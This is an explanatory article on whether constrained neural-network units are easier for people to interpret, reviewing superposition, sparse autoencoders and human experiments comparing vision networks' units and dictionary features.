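# Are neural-network units trained under interpretability constraints easier for people to understand?

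## What is a constrained unit, and what would show that people understand it better?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small components. Each component multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple formula called the activation function to the sum, and passes the outcome on. A unit is an internal component whose activity researchers examine on its own, such as a neuron in a language model or a channel in an image network, which detects the same pattern at every position in the picture. The number a unit outputs for a given input is its activation, and the unit "fires" when that number is high. Researchers usually don't choose in advance what a unit will fire for. That depends on how training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's loss, the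 measure of its errors.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, often by finding out what single units respond to. Some prefer to change a network's architecture or training in the hope that each unit will end up with one meaning that a person can grasp. A unit in such a network is a constrained unit, and the matching unit in a network trained without the change is an ordinary unit. Experiments can test whether people understand constrained units better, but the answer depends a good deal on what the experimenter counts as understanding.

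### Cat faces and car fronts

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers commonly see what a unit responds to by collecting exemplars, the real images from a dataset that activate it most strongly, or by making a feature visualization, a synthetic image optimised to activate it strongly. This unit's visualizations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle property that cats and cars might share. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

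Units with several meanings make it hard to work out from a network's weights how it works. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the link between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens. It holds that a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. For example, a layer with two units, A and B, might have to store three features. A cat face produces the activations (1, 0), a dog head produces (0, 1) and a car front produces (1, 1). Later layers can still distinguish the three, but anyone who inspects unit A alone sees it fire for both cat faces and car fronts. Storing features this way causes interference, because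 a photograph of a cat beside a dog also produces (1, 1), and later layers cannot distinguish it from a car. If cats and dogs seldom appear together, this error is rare, and the layer can represent an extra feature with little loss of accuracy.

Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's possible activations. A layer of *n* units has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A large layer could therefore hold far more features than it has units, with only slight interference, so long as few of them occur at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses small artificial networks to study when this happens. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, the features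 cannot each have their own neuron.

### Why a constraint might help

Features don't necessarily line up with single units. If a network only multiplies and adds, rotating a layer's axes and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the outputs unchanged, so features have no particular reason to line up with individual units. An activation function removes this freedom because it usually acts on each unit separately. According to Elhage and colleagues, the activation function encourages features to line up with units, while the shortage of units pushes them into superposition. Designers add constraints to help keep features lined up with units, either by penalizing the spread of a feature across units or by making units less scarce.

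- Some activation functions make the units in a layer compete, so that a strong activation shrinks the weaker ones around it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, proposed one such function, the softmax linear unit.
- A penalty on activity adds the total size of the activations, times a constant, to the loss. A feature that puts an activation of 1 on a single unit adds 1 to that total. The same feature at the same overall strength, spread evenly over four units, puts 0.5 on each and adds 2.
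- Designers can force most weights to zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, do this to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so that each neuron has only a few connections through which to spread a concept.
- A mixture-of-experts network contains a router that sends each input to a few small blocks of units, the experts, and leaves the rest idle. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives one reason to expect clearer meanings, which is that each expert receives only a related subset of the inputs. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) goes a step further and redesigns the router to favour experts with more interpretable activations.
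- Designers can tie units to labelled concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one layer has exactly one unit per concept ("bone spurs", for a network that grades arthritis), and training pushes each unit to match labels that people supplied.

Unlike the rest, the concept bottleneck requires someone to choose the units' meanings beforehand. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) notes that an expert can correct a mispredicted concept while the network is in use, which may improve its final answer. But choosing the meanings doesn't guarantee interpretability, because a unit can output the right label for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) argues that a unit named after a concept need not respond to anything in the input that a person would recognise as that concept.

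Constraints probably also reduce a network's performance. Language models carry information about people whose names, Elhage and colleagues estimate, appear less than once in a million tokens (words or fragments of words). A unit reserved for one such person would be inactive nearly all the time. If networks use superposition to avoid that waste, a network with a fixed number of units should perform worse without it. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls it unsettled whether designers should encourage single-meaning neurons.

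Dictionary features differ from constrained units, though the two are easy to confuse. To get dictionary features, researchers leave the original network unchanged and train a second, small network, a sparse autoencoder, on its activations. The autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from the list. Its designers keep most entries at zero by either penalising their size or allowing exactly *K* of them to be active at a time; *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes both methods. Each entry corresponds to a dictionary feature, which is a direction in the original network's activation space. For the two-unit layer above, a successful autoencoder would produce three dictionary features, one each for cats, dogs and cars, while unit A would still fire for both cats and cars.

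The penalty in a sparse autoencoder often has the same formula as the penalty on activity in the list above, but it affects only the autoencoder's training, not the network under study. So when dictionary features are clearer than neurons, that is evidence about a method of analysis and doesn't show whether training the network under a constraint would have produced clearer neurons.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

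Experimenters who report that a unit is interpretable may have measured any of four things.

The least demanding kind of understanding is recognition, which means seeing that the inputs that activate a unit have something in common. In a forced-choice test, a person sees examples for a unit and then picks which of two new images activates it more. In an intruder test, a person has to find the one item that does not belong among several that activate the unit. Neither test requires the person to say what the common pattern is. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) defend this kind of measure in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They argue that many everyday categories resist exact definition, so it makes sense to measure people's judgements directly.

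Naming a unit's pattern is harder than sorting images by it, because the judge has to put the pattern into words. Olah and colleagues describe units in InceptionV1 that fire when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. These units confused the researchers at first. A person might well sort such images correctly for some time before finding the description.

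A harder test of an explanation in words is whether it predicts the unit's activations on new inputs. These inputs must be held-out data, meaning that nobody used them to write or choose the explanation. Otherwise, the explanation may only describe quirks of the examples it came from. The two usual measures are a simulation score, which measures how closely the activations a judge predicts from the explanation match the real ones, and a detection score, which measures how often a judge given only the explanation correctly says whether a passage activates the unit.

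Finally, an explanation may predict what changes when the unit is removed. Researchers test this by ablation, which means setting a unit or a weight to zero (or, in some studies, freezing a unit at its average activation) and measuring how the network's output changes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) applies this test to single weights. Ablating a weight should degrade the output on inputs where the explanation says the weight matters, and should have almost no effect on other inputs. Without the second check, an explanation could pass even if the weight mattered on every input.

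A hypothetical unit U in an image network shows how much these measurements can differ. U is tested on 10,000 held-out photographs, 100 of which show the front of a car. Its 20 strongest exemplars all show red cars head-on in daylight. People who look at them choose correctly in nearly every forced-choice trial, provided that the test images are also extreme cases, and they readily write down "fires for car fronts". But U fires for 400 of the 10,000 photographs, and only 40 of those show car fronts, all red. The other 360 show cat faces and tiled floors, which activate U weakly.

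The explanation therefore misses 90% of the photographs for which U fires, and it is wrong about 60 of the 100 car fronts. A judge who is given that explanation and an even mix of photographs that do and do not activate U will be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. U passes the recognition test and gets a confident name, but the name hardly predicts when U fires.

Many units in the artificial networks of Elhage and colleagues resemble U. They have one primary feature with a large weight and secondary features with smaller weights, so their strongest activations look pure and their weaker ones are a mixture. Exemplars are taken from the strongest activations. Even a better account of when U fires would not establish what the network uses U for. If another unit also carries the signal for red cars, ablating U might change only how the network handles cats.

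### What a fair comparison needs

If people do better on units from a network trained with a constraint than on units from one trained without it, several things besides the constraint could have caused the difference.

A constrained network might be easier to understand only because it is worse at its task. In their paper on softmax linear units, Elhage and colleagues give the example of replacing a network with a linear regression, which is easy to interpret but performs badly. The constrained and unconstrained networks should therefore match in size and loss, but if the constraint hurts performance, matching both is impossible without some other change. "Size" is also ambiguous. Gao and colleagues can make a network wider while holding its number of nonzero weights fixed, so two networks may have the same number of nonzero weights but very different widths. Experimenters who cannot match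 everything should at least report what they matched and what they allowed to differ.

A study should pick units at random from each network. Hand-picked units show that clear units exist, which few people now doubt, but they are little evidence of how common clear units are. The sample also has to be large enough to detect a difference between the networks. With 60 units from each network, about half of them judged clear, the 95% margin of error on that difference is roughly 18 percentage points.

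Judges should not know which network a unit came from. This matters most when the judges designed the constraint themselves, and when the task is loosely defined, such as deciding whether a set of examples "makes sense".

A score also means little without its chance level, the score a person would get with no useful information about the unit. Chance is 50% for choosing between two images and 20% for finding one intruder among five items. A yes-or-no rating of clarity has no chance level that can be calculated in advance, because people can find a theme in almost anything. Experimenters can estimate one by mixing in randomly drawn sets of examples and counting how often judges call those clear.

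Judgments of sampled units can also miss other effects of a constraint. The constraint may make the units that judges look at clearer by moving what is hard to interpret elsewhere, for example into weak activations that no exemplar shows. Elhage and colleagues raise this worry about their own softmax linear unit. The constraint may also lead the network to drop its less important features, which leaves fewer things to understand. And it may fill the network with parts that are easy to explain because they do nothing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim exclude weights that are exactly zero from their rates for this reason, and units that never fire should be excluded too. One way to measure how much the network relies on everything outside the units that judges found clear would be to ablate it and see how far the loss rises.

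## Do people understand the units of larger or newer vision networks any better?

People probably don't understand the units of larger or newer vision networks any better, at least when nobody designed the networks to be interpretable. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected judgments from more than 1,900 people about units in nine image networks. Participants did no better on the newest and largest networks than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old. The researchers concluded that designers who want interpretable units will have to aim for them. All nine networks contain only ordinary units, so the experiment gives an idea of how well people do without an interpretability constraint, but it didn't test whether one would help.

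### One trial

In this forced-choice test, the right side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate a unit very strongly, and the left side shows nine that activate it very weakly or negatively. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. Participants pick the query image that goes better with the images on the right. They click 1, 2 or 3 next to their choice to indicate their confidence, and a green or red frame then shows whether they were right.

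If the unit fires for car fronts, the images on the right would show cars, those on the left might show fields and birds, and one of the query images would show another car. Participants don't need to know what a unit is. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing would average 50%.

The reference images can be either exemplars or feature visualizations, but the query images are always photographs. To make the task as easy as possible, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose photographs that produced extreme activations. For each unit, they used the 180 photographs in ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled images) that activated it most strongly as references, and the next 20 as query images. They chose the weakly activating photographs in the same way, starting from those that activated the unit least. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million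 photographs, so the strongly activating query image was always among the unit's top 200, or roughly the top 0.02%.

### Exemplars against feature visualizations

The trial comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), which used it to compare natural exemplars with synthetic feature visualizations as explanations of units in InceptionV1. There was good reason to expect feature visualizations to work better. If a unit responds to feathers, its exemplars will be full of birds, and a person looking at them can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. A feature visualization is supposed to contain only what activates the unit.

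Exemplars helped people more than feature visualizations did. In a first experiment with ten people, participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with exemplars as references, 82% with feature visualizations, and close to 50% with no references. They were also more confident with exemplars, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91% with exemplars and 72% with feature visualizations. Accuracy was lower when people saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, at 73% with an exemplar and 64% with a feature visualization.

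Two smaller findings made larger experiments practical. People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't, so researchers could recruit crowd workers. Units that experts had picked as especially interpretable scored only slightly higher than randomly drawn ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

One could object that exemplars had an unfair advantage because the query images were also extreme photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how units behave on natural images. That seems right, but they also acknowledge that less extreme query images might well have given lower scores. They were often surprised that participants chose correctly, and couldn't explain how the participants did it. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone could say what the unit responds to.

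### Covering part of a photograph

Matching whole photographs doesn't show whether people know which part of a photograph makes a unit fire. A unit that responds to dogs' eyes and a unit that responds to whole dog faces would have similar exemplars. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, changed the task to separate such cases. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, placing a plain square where it lowered the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and had to say which copy activated the unit more.

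In an experiment with 323 crowd workers, each participant saw one type of reference image or none. Those who saw feature visualizations were right 67% of the time. Participants did just as well with exemplars, a mixture of the two, or exemplars blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time.

That 60% shows that people can beat chance without knowing anything about the unit. For example, a square over a patch of empty sky is unlikely to change the unit's activation much, whatever the unit responds to. The simple rule of always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered scored about 63%. The reference images added only six or seven percentage points to what people could work out from the query images alone. Two of the authors took the test and did just 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't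 explain the low scores.

The square had a fixed size, so it may often have covered more or less than the part that mattered, and the experiment included only a small sample of units from one network. Even so, the results differ greatly from those of the earlier experiment, in which people could usually tell which of two photographs activated a unit in InceptionV1. Here, the same kinds of reference images hardly helped people tell which part of a photograph was responsible for the activation.

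### Nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the original trial to compare networks. They had two reasons to think that the units of larger networks might be easier to understand. Networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same properties of the image. And if superposition occurs because a network has too few units, there should be less of it in a larger network.

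They chose networks that differ in four ways:

- Size. GoogLeNet has 6.8 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest network, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million.
- Design. ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and WideResNet-50 are deeper or wider networks than GoogLeNet. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.
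- Training data. ResNet-50 and ViT-B each appear in two versions, one trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and one on 400 million images with captions. The second kind of training goes by the name CLIP.
- Adversarial robustness. A second copy of ResNet-50 has had training that helps it withstand tiny changes to the pixels, chosen to make it misclassify an image.

The best-controlled comparisons are between the standard ResNet-50 and its wider and robust versions. ConvNeXt differs from GoogLeNet in nearly every way, so a gap between them could not be attributed to size. The CLIP networks learned to match images with captions instead of sorting them into categories, so their task differs as well as their data.

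The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network. They picked a layer first and then a unit within it, so that later layers, which usually have more units, would not dominate the sample. For each network and each type of reference image, 63 people completed 40 trials each, which gave 30 responses per unit, all from different people. The vision transformers were tested only with exemplars because the researchers knew of no accepted way to make feature visualizations for them.

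Crowd workers are paid by the task, which gives them a reason to hurry, so the checks were strict. Workers needed at least 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate to take part. They were excluded if they failed the practice trials, got more than one of five obvious trials wrong, finished implausibly fast or slowly, or nearly always clicked the same position. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed. About 10,600 were rejected only because the worker had already taken part once. The scores therefore describe people who were paying attention, and since the same rules applied to every network, the exclusions shouldn't favour any of them.

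### About 80% everywhere

With exemplars, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time on every network, and most differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but more accurate networks did not have more interpretable units. Neither did networks whose decisions were more like people's. With feature visualizations, participants scored lower on every network, and their scores tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose.

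A nonsignificant result can mean that a study was too small to detect a difference. In a pilot with members of their laboratory, the researchers found that scores varied between units with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. They decided that a 10-point gap between two networks would matter in practice and calculated how many units they needed to detect it. With 84 units per network and that much variation, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two networks is about 4.5 points, and correcting for the 36 possible pairs of networks makes it wider. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of scale or architecture, but a three-point gap could easily have gone undetected.

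The authors also suggest in places that interpretability has got worse, since ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored below GoogLeNet, but the evidence for this is weaker. Following earlier work, they took GoogLeNet's units only from the last layers of its building blocks, while their samples from most other networks included layers inside the blocks. This difference may explain some of GoogLeNet's lead. Its lead with feature visualizations may also be partly due to researchers having developed the method mainly on GoogLeNet, though the authors tried to correct for this by choosing the most important settings separately for each unit.

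More recent evidence is similar, though it concerns dictionary features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to click where in a new image a feature would fire. On a scale where 50 is chance, a conventionally trained vision transformer scored 86, and four newer networks of matching size scored between 71 and 80. There is some evidence of a decline, and neither study suggests that better networks have clearer units.

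### The gain for the robust network

With feature visualizations as references, people scored significantly higher on units from a ResNet-50 trained for robustness than on units from the standard one. They also scored higher on its units than on those of every other network except GoogLeNet. The robust network had no such advantage when the references were exemplars.

This may be because of how feature visualizations are made. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. In a standard network, many adjustments raise the activation without looking like anything to a person, and the program tends to find them. Robust training removes many of these, so the program is more likely to produce an image with recognisable shapes. If this account is right, robust training improved the pictures of the units, but what the units respond to is about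 as clear as it was before.

Anyone who tests constrained units could run into the same problem. A constraint might raise people's scores by making the explanation method work better, and an experimenter who used only that method would wrongly conclude that the units were easier to understand. Using exemplars as well is an easy precaution, because they are real photographs and don't depend on how well an optimisation procedure works. In this experiment, exemplars were far more helpful than feature visualizations for every network, including the robust one. With exemplars, people were also right more often when they were confident on almost all networks, but with feature visualizations this was true for at most two.

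### Differences within a network

Although the averages were similar, units within a single network varied widely. People chose correctly nearly every time for some units and did no better than guessing for others. Units that were easy to understand with exemplars were not reliably easy with feature visualizations. The two scores were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general pattern. A unit's score therefore depends on how the unit is explained.

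Depth in the network explained little of this variation, except in two networks. In the CLIP version of the vision transformer, later layers were clearly more interpretable than earlier ones, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between a layer's position and its score (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). In the CLIP version of ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.39. For the other seven networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel report values between −0.16 and 0.28, none of them significant. They suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers clearer and earlier ones less clear. An average over all layers would miss such a change, and it could also miss the effect of a constraint that helps only some layers.

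### Harder query images

People seem to understand these units fairly well, given their score of 80%. To test the limits of that understanding, the researchers repeated the experiment on the standard ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme query images. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then the 95th, and finally the 85th. They also chose a weakly activating photograph closer to the middle of the unit's activation range.

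Scores fell steeply at the first step up in difficulty. With feature visualizations, they dropped almost to chance, so the authors did not test them at the harder levels. With exemplars, they dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling. The units that did best in the easy version were not reliably the ones whose scores held up. By an oversight, the authors did not use exactly the same units at every level, but the result was much the same for the 63 units that all levels shared.

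That first step is small, because a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of all photographs do. In a set of 1.28 million, it ranks at about 12,800, whereas the query images in the easy version rank between 181 and 200. So the easy score measures how well people understand a unit on a tiny fraction of the images it processes.

The harder versions would be unfair if a unit behaved one way for its very strongest images and another way for moderately strong ones, because exemplars of the first behaviour would not help people judge the second. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which might indicate separate kinds of behaviour, and found one smooth peak that tailed off gradually. This evidence is limited because it comes from 15 units in GoogLeNet, which was not one of the networks in the difficulty experiment. A smooth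 distribution also doesn't rule out a mixture of behaviours, since a unit might respond to cats and to cars over the same range of strengths.

The drop could also occur even if people understood the units. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, with an average of about 1,280 training photographs in each, or 0.1% of the total. Suppose a unit fires only for school buses. If school buses appear mainly in their own category, nearly all the photographs of them will rank well above the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Neither query image at that percentile would then contain a bus, and something incidental, such as a patch of yellow, would determine which one activated the unit more. People would fail this trial even if they understood the unit perfectly well.

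So the drop shows that a person who has seen a unit's exemplars can predict little about its activations outside the extreme top of its range, but it doesn't show that most units are polysemantic. How much this limit matters depends on whether the network uses those weaker activations, which only something like an ablation could reveal.

### Sparse and localised activity

Many constraints, such as a penalty on activity, are based on the idea that a unit is easier to understand if it fires rarely. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had scores for how well people understood hundreds of ordinary units, so they could check whether the units that happened to fire rarely scored highest.

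A channel in an image network produces a map of activations, one for each position in the picture. The researchers measured sparseness both as the share of positions where the activation was zero or below, averaged over a large set of photographs, and as the share of photographs for which the entire map was zero or below. Both measures were at most weakly related to the interpretability scores. The researchers also tested whether units were easier to understand when their activity was concentrated in one spot, since people might then more easily see what caused it. They measured this concentration by the local contrast of the maps, which had rank correlations with the scores of −0.24 to 0.14 across the networks tested.

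These results are evidence against a simple version of the idea, that any rarely active unit is likely to be clear. This may be because a rarely active unit can still have several meanings. For example, a unit that fires only for cat faces and car fronts is inactive on most photographs, and superposition works best for rare features like these.

These results are weaker evidence against the constraints themselves. The comparisons were between units within networks trained without pressure towards sparse activity, so the correlation doesn't show what adding that pressure would do. A penalty might change which features share a unit as well as how often the unit fires. Only a direct comparison of constrained and ordinary units could settle that.

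A later experiment by Colin and colleagues challenges the finding about localised activity. Using dictionary features, they found that people best understood the networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas. The rank correlation between how localised a network's features were and people's success at clicking on the right place was 0.91. But they compared the averages of only six networks, while Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared single units. Both results could be correct if, for instance, localised activity is a mark of networks that are easier to understand for some other reason, but doesn't make one unit in a network clearer than another.

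### Must interpretability be designed for?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel conclude that units won't automatically become interpretable as networks improve, and that designers should therefore optimise for interpretability explicitly. The first conclusion follows from their data within limits, since their largest network has only about 13 times as many parameters as their smallest. They did not test the largest vision network of the time, which had 22 billion parameters, because its developers had not released it. They thought including it was unlikely to change the results, which is a reasonable extrapolation given how little the results varied between the networks they tested.

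The second half is a recommendation that the experiment can't support by itself, because none of the nine networks had a constraint meant to make its units clearer. If every network scores about 80%, explicit design might be what is needed, but it might also make no difference. Some features may have no counterpart among the concepts people use. Or features may be spread over many units in any network that performs well, in which case looking at single units is the wrong approach. The authors acknowledge that they assume features line up with units. They take some encouragement from people doing better than chance, but accept that this doesn't rule out other arrangements.

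The test may also have missed a real difference between the networks. Colin and colleagues later found that people score above 50% on these trials even when the strongly activating references carry almost no information, so part of each score may not reflect understanding of the unit.

Of the networks in the experiment, the robust ResNet-50 comes closest to testing whether units can be made clearer by design. Its developers weren't trying to make its units interpretable, but other researchers had argued that robust training would help people see what units respond to. It didn't noticeably help when people were shown exemplars. This one case isn't enough to draw conclusions about constraints that act directly on how features are spread over units, such as a penalty on activity, but it shows that plausible arguments for why a kind of training should produce clearer units need to be tested on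 people.

Testing units on people is expensive. The researchers spent about $12,000 on crowd workers, and they estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), hoping that others would use it to build a cheaper, automatic measure that agrees with people. The first version, from July 2023, had over 120,000 responses, and the dataset later grew to more than 130,000. It covers 767 units and includes the images participants saw, their choices, their confidence and their reaction times. Responses that failed the checks are included separately. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* has since described an automatic measure that reproduces the ranking of the nine networks.

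The further hope was that designers could train networks to do well on such a measure. The difficulty experiment is a reason to choose the version of the task carefully. Training on the easy version could make the few hundred photographs that activate each unit most strongly more consistent, but leave those that activate it more weakly as mixed as before.

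## Was that flat result produced by the test itself?

The test may have produced part of the flat result. In a forced-choice trial, people can find the right photograph by ruling out the wrong one, without understanding what the unit responds to. If ruling out works better for some networks than for others, similar scores don't mean that people understood the networks equally well. Colin and colleagues checked this with a control experiment on two of the nine networks, then designed two tasks to replace the forced-choice test.

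### Ruling out the corn

The control experiment used ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, the vision transformer from the original study. The trials were the same as before, except that the reference images that strongly activate the unit were replaced with images from the middle of its range, at about rank 25,000 out of 50,000 photographs. People can learn almost nothing from such images about what makes the unit fire, so they should have scored about 50%. They scored 60% on ResNet-50 and 53% on ViT-B/32.

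This was possible because the weakly activating reference images were still on the screen. The wrong query image comes from the same extreme of the unit's range, so it often resembles them. In one of the paper's examples, these images make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. Anyone who then sees corn in one query image can pick the other, even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common.

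A person who knows what lowers a unit's activation knows something about the unit, but people who use a unit to explain a network usually want to know what makes it fire.

In the original study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32, so the ranking reverses. But the reversal depends on the choice to subtract. Another way to correct for the baseline is to assume that people recognise the pattern in some fraction of trials and always answer those correctly, and that they score at the baseline in the rest. That fraction is the gain over the baseline divided by the gap between the baseline and 100%, which is 23/40 for ResNet-50 and 27/47 for ViT-B/32. Both are about 57%, so the two networks tie under this assumption.

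The control experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that raw scores are hard to compare than it does that ViT-B/32 is the easier network to understand. A raw score of 80% would mean recognition in 57% of trials if the baseline were 53%, but in only 50% of trials if the baseline were 60%. Unequal baselines could hide a seven-point difference in recognition between any two of the nine networks.

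### Where does the feature fire?

In the first replacement task, people see a feature explained with a feature visualization, nine exemplars and nine heatmaps that show where it fires in each exemplar. They then click where they expect it to fire in a new image, so they have no wrong image to rule out. Colin and colleagues call the result of this task localizability.

A heatmap of the new image supplies the correct answer. A method called RISE makes these heatmaps by covering random parts of an image many times and recording how strongly the feature still fires. The score for a click takes three steps:

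1. Smooth the heatmap, so that each point reflects its surroundings, and read off its value where the person clicked.
2. Find *p*, the share of the image's pixels whose value is no higher than that, and *m*, the share whose value is no higher than the heatmap's average.
3. If *p* is below *m*, the score is 0.5 × *p* / *m*. Otherwise it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*).

A click on a spot of average heat thus scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest spot scores 1. Suppose a feature fires for beaks, and 80% of the pixels in a picture of a bird are no hotter than average, so *m* is 0.8. A click near the beak, on a pixel at least as hot as 95% of the image, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2, or about 0.88. A click on the sky, where *p* is 0.4, scores 0.25. The third step is there because raw values of *p* are hard to compare when some features light up a small spot and others half the picture.

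Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but someone who clicked at random would average 0.75 − 0.5 × *m*, or 0.35 for the bird, because every value of *p* would be equally likely. In practice, someone who had learned nothing from the explanation would probably click on the main object rather than at random, and might score fairly well, since these features matter for classifying images. We can't tell from the formula how much of a score comes from that habit, or whether the habit helps more with some networks than with others. A control with uninformative explanations, like the one for the forced-choice test, could measure this.

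The task also assumes that the feature fires somewhere in the new image, so it tests whether people know where a feature fires, not whether they can tell which images activate it at all.

### What would you call it?

In the other task, people see the same kind of explanation, write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The researchers score the descriptions in two ways.

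Plausibility measures how well a description fits the exemplars. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, converts the description and a small crop from each exemplar into lists of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between the description and the crops. Each crop is centred on the hottest point of the heatmap and covers about a fifth of the image, so that naming the main object is not enough. For one feature, "stingray" scored 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290. In practice, scores run from about 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with another feature's images averages 0.19.

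Agreement measures how similarly different people describe the same feature. It doesn't need an image model as a judge, but people can agree on a wrong description. Plausibility has a related weakness, because its crops come from the same nine exemplars that people saw when they wrote the description, rather than from held-out data.

### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues ran both tasks on six networks. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned to sort photographs into labelled categories. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

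The units were dictionary features instead of channels or neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, had argued that superposition can undermine explanations of single neurons. For each network, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from only the last layer of the part that processes images, using about 1.28 million photographs. Each autoencoder had ten times as many features as the layer has dimensions.

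They then took one image from each of 559 broad categories and used the same images for all six networks. For each network, they chose the three features that contributed most to classifying each image, which made 1,677 trials per network. They left out features that fire on most inputs, and between 545 and 1,305 different features remained for each network. Because this selection favours features that a classifier relies on, the scores describe a network's important features and may not hold for the rest.

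Most features got few responses. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, the researchers found that an average over 30 neurons with all their trials was more stable than an average over all 80 with three trials on a single image each. They therefore spread their budget over many features, which is sensible for comparing networks but gives little information about any one feature.

Of about 440 people recruited, 377 passed the checks on practice trials, attention and time, and they gave about 13,400 responses. Colin, Oliver and Serre report in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* that 228 of these people did the clicking task, which leaves 149 who wrote descriptions. The table gives median localizability (multiplied by 100), median plausibility and average confidence.

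| Network | Training | Localizability (RISE) | Localizability (HSIC) | Plausibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

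With the RISE heatmaps, ViT-B beat all four foundation models at localizability by a statistically significant margin. The plausibility scores have little room to vary, so they look close together, but SigLIP's score is about a quarter lower than ViT-S's when both are measured from the chance level of 0.19. The choice of CLIP as judge doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The researchers rescored the descriptions with six other image-and-text models, and among the five networks of ViT-B's size, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last, even when a SigLIP model was the judge.

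The scores depend on the heatmaps, as the HSIC column shows. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using HSIC, another method that alters parts of an image to find where a feature fires, ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP, and ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. They conclude that the broad ordering holds, and DINOv2 and SigLIP do stay at the bottom. But their abstract's stronger claim, that every foundation model falls below the supervised networks, doesn't hold for localizability under HSIC.

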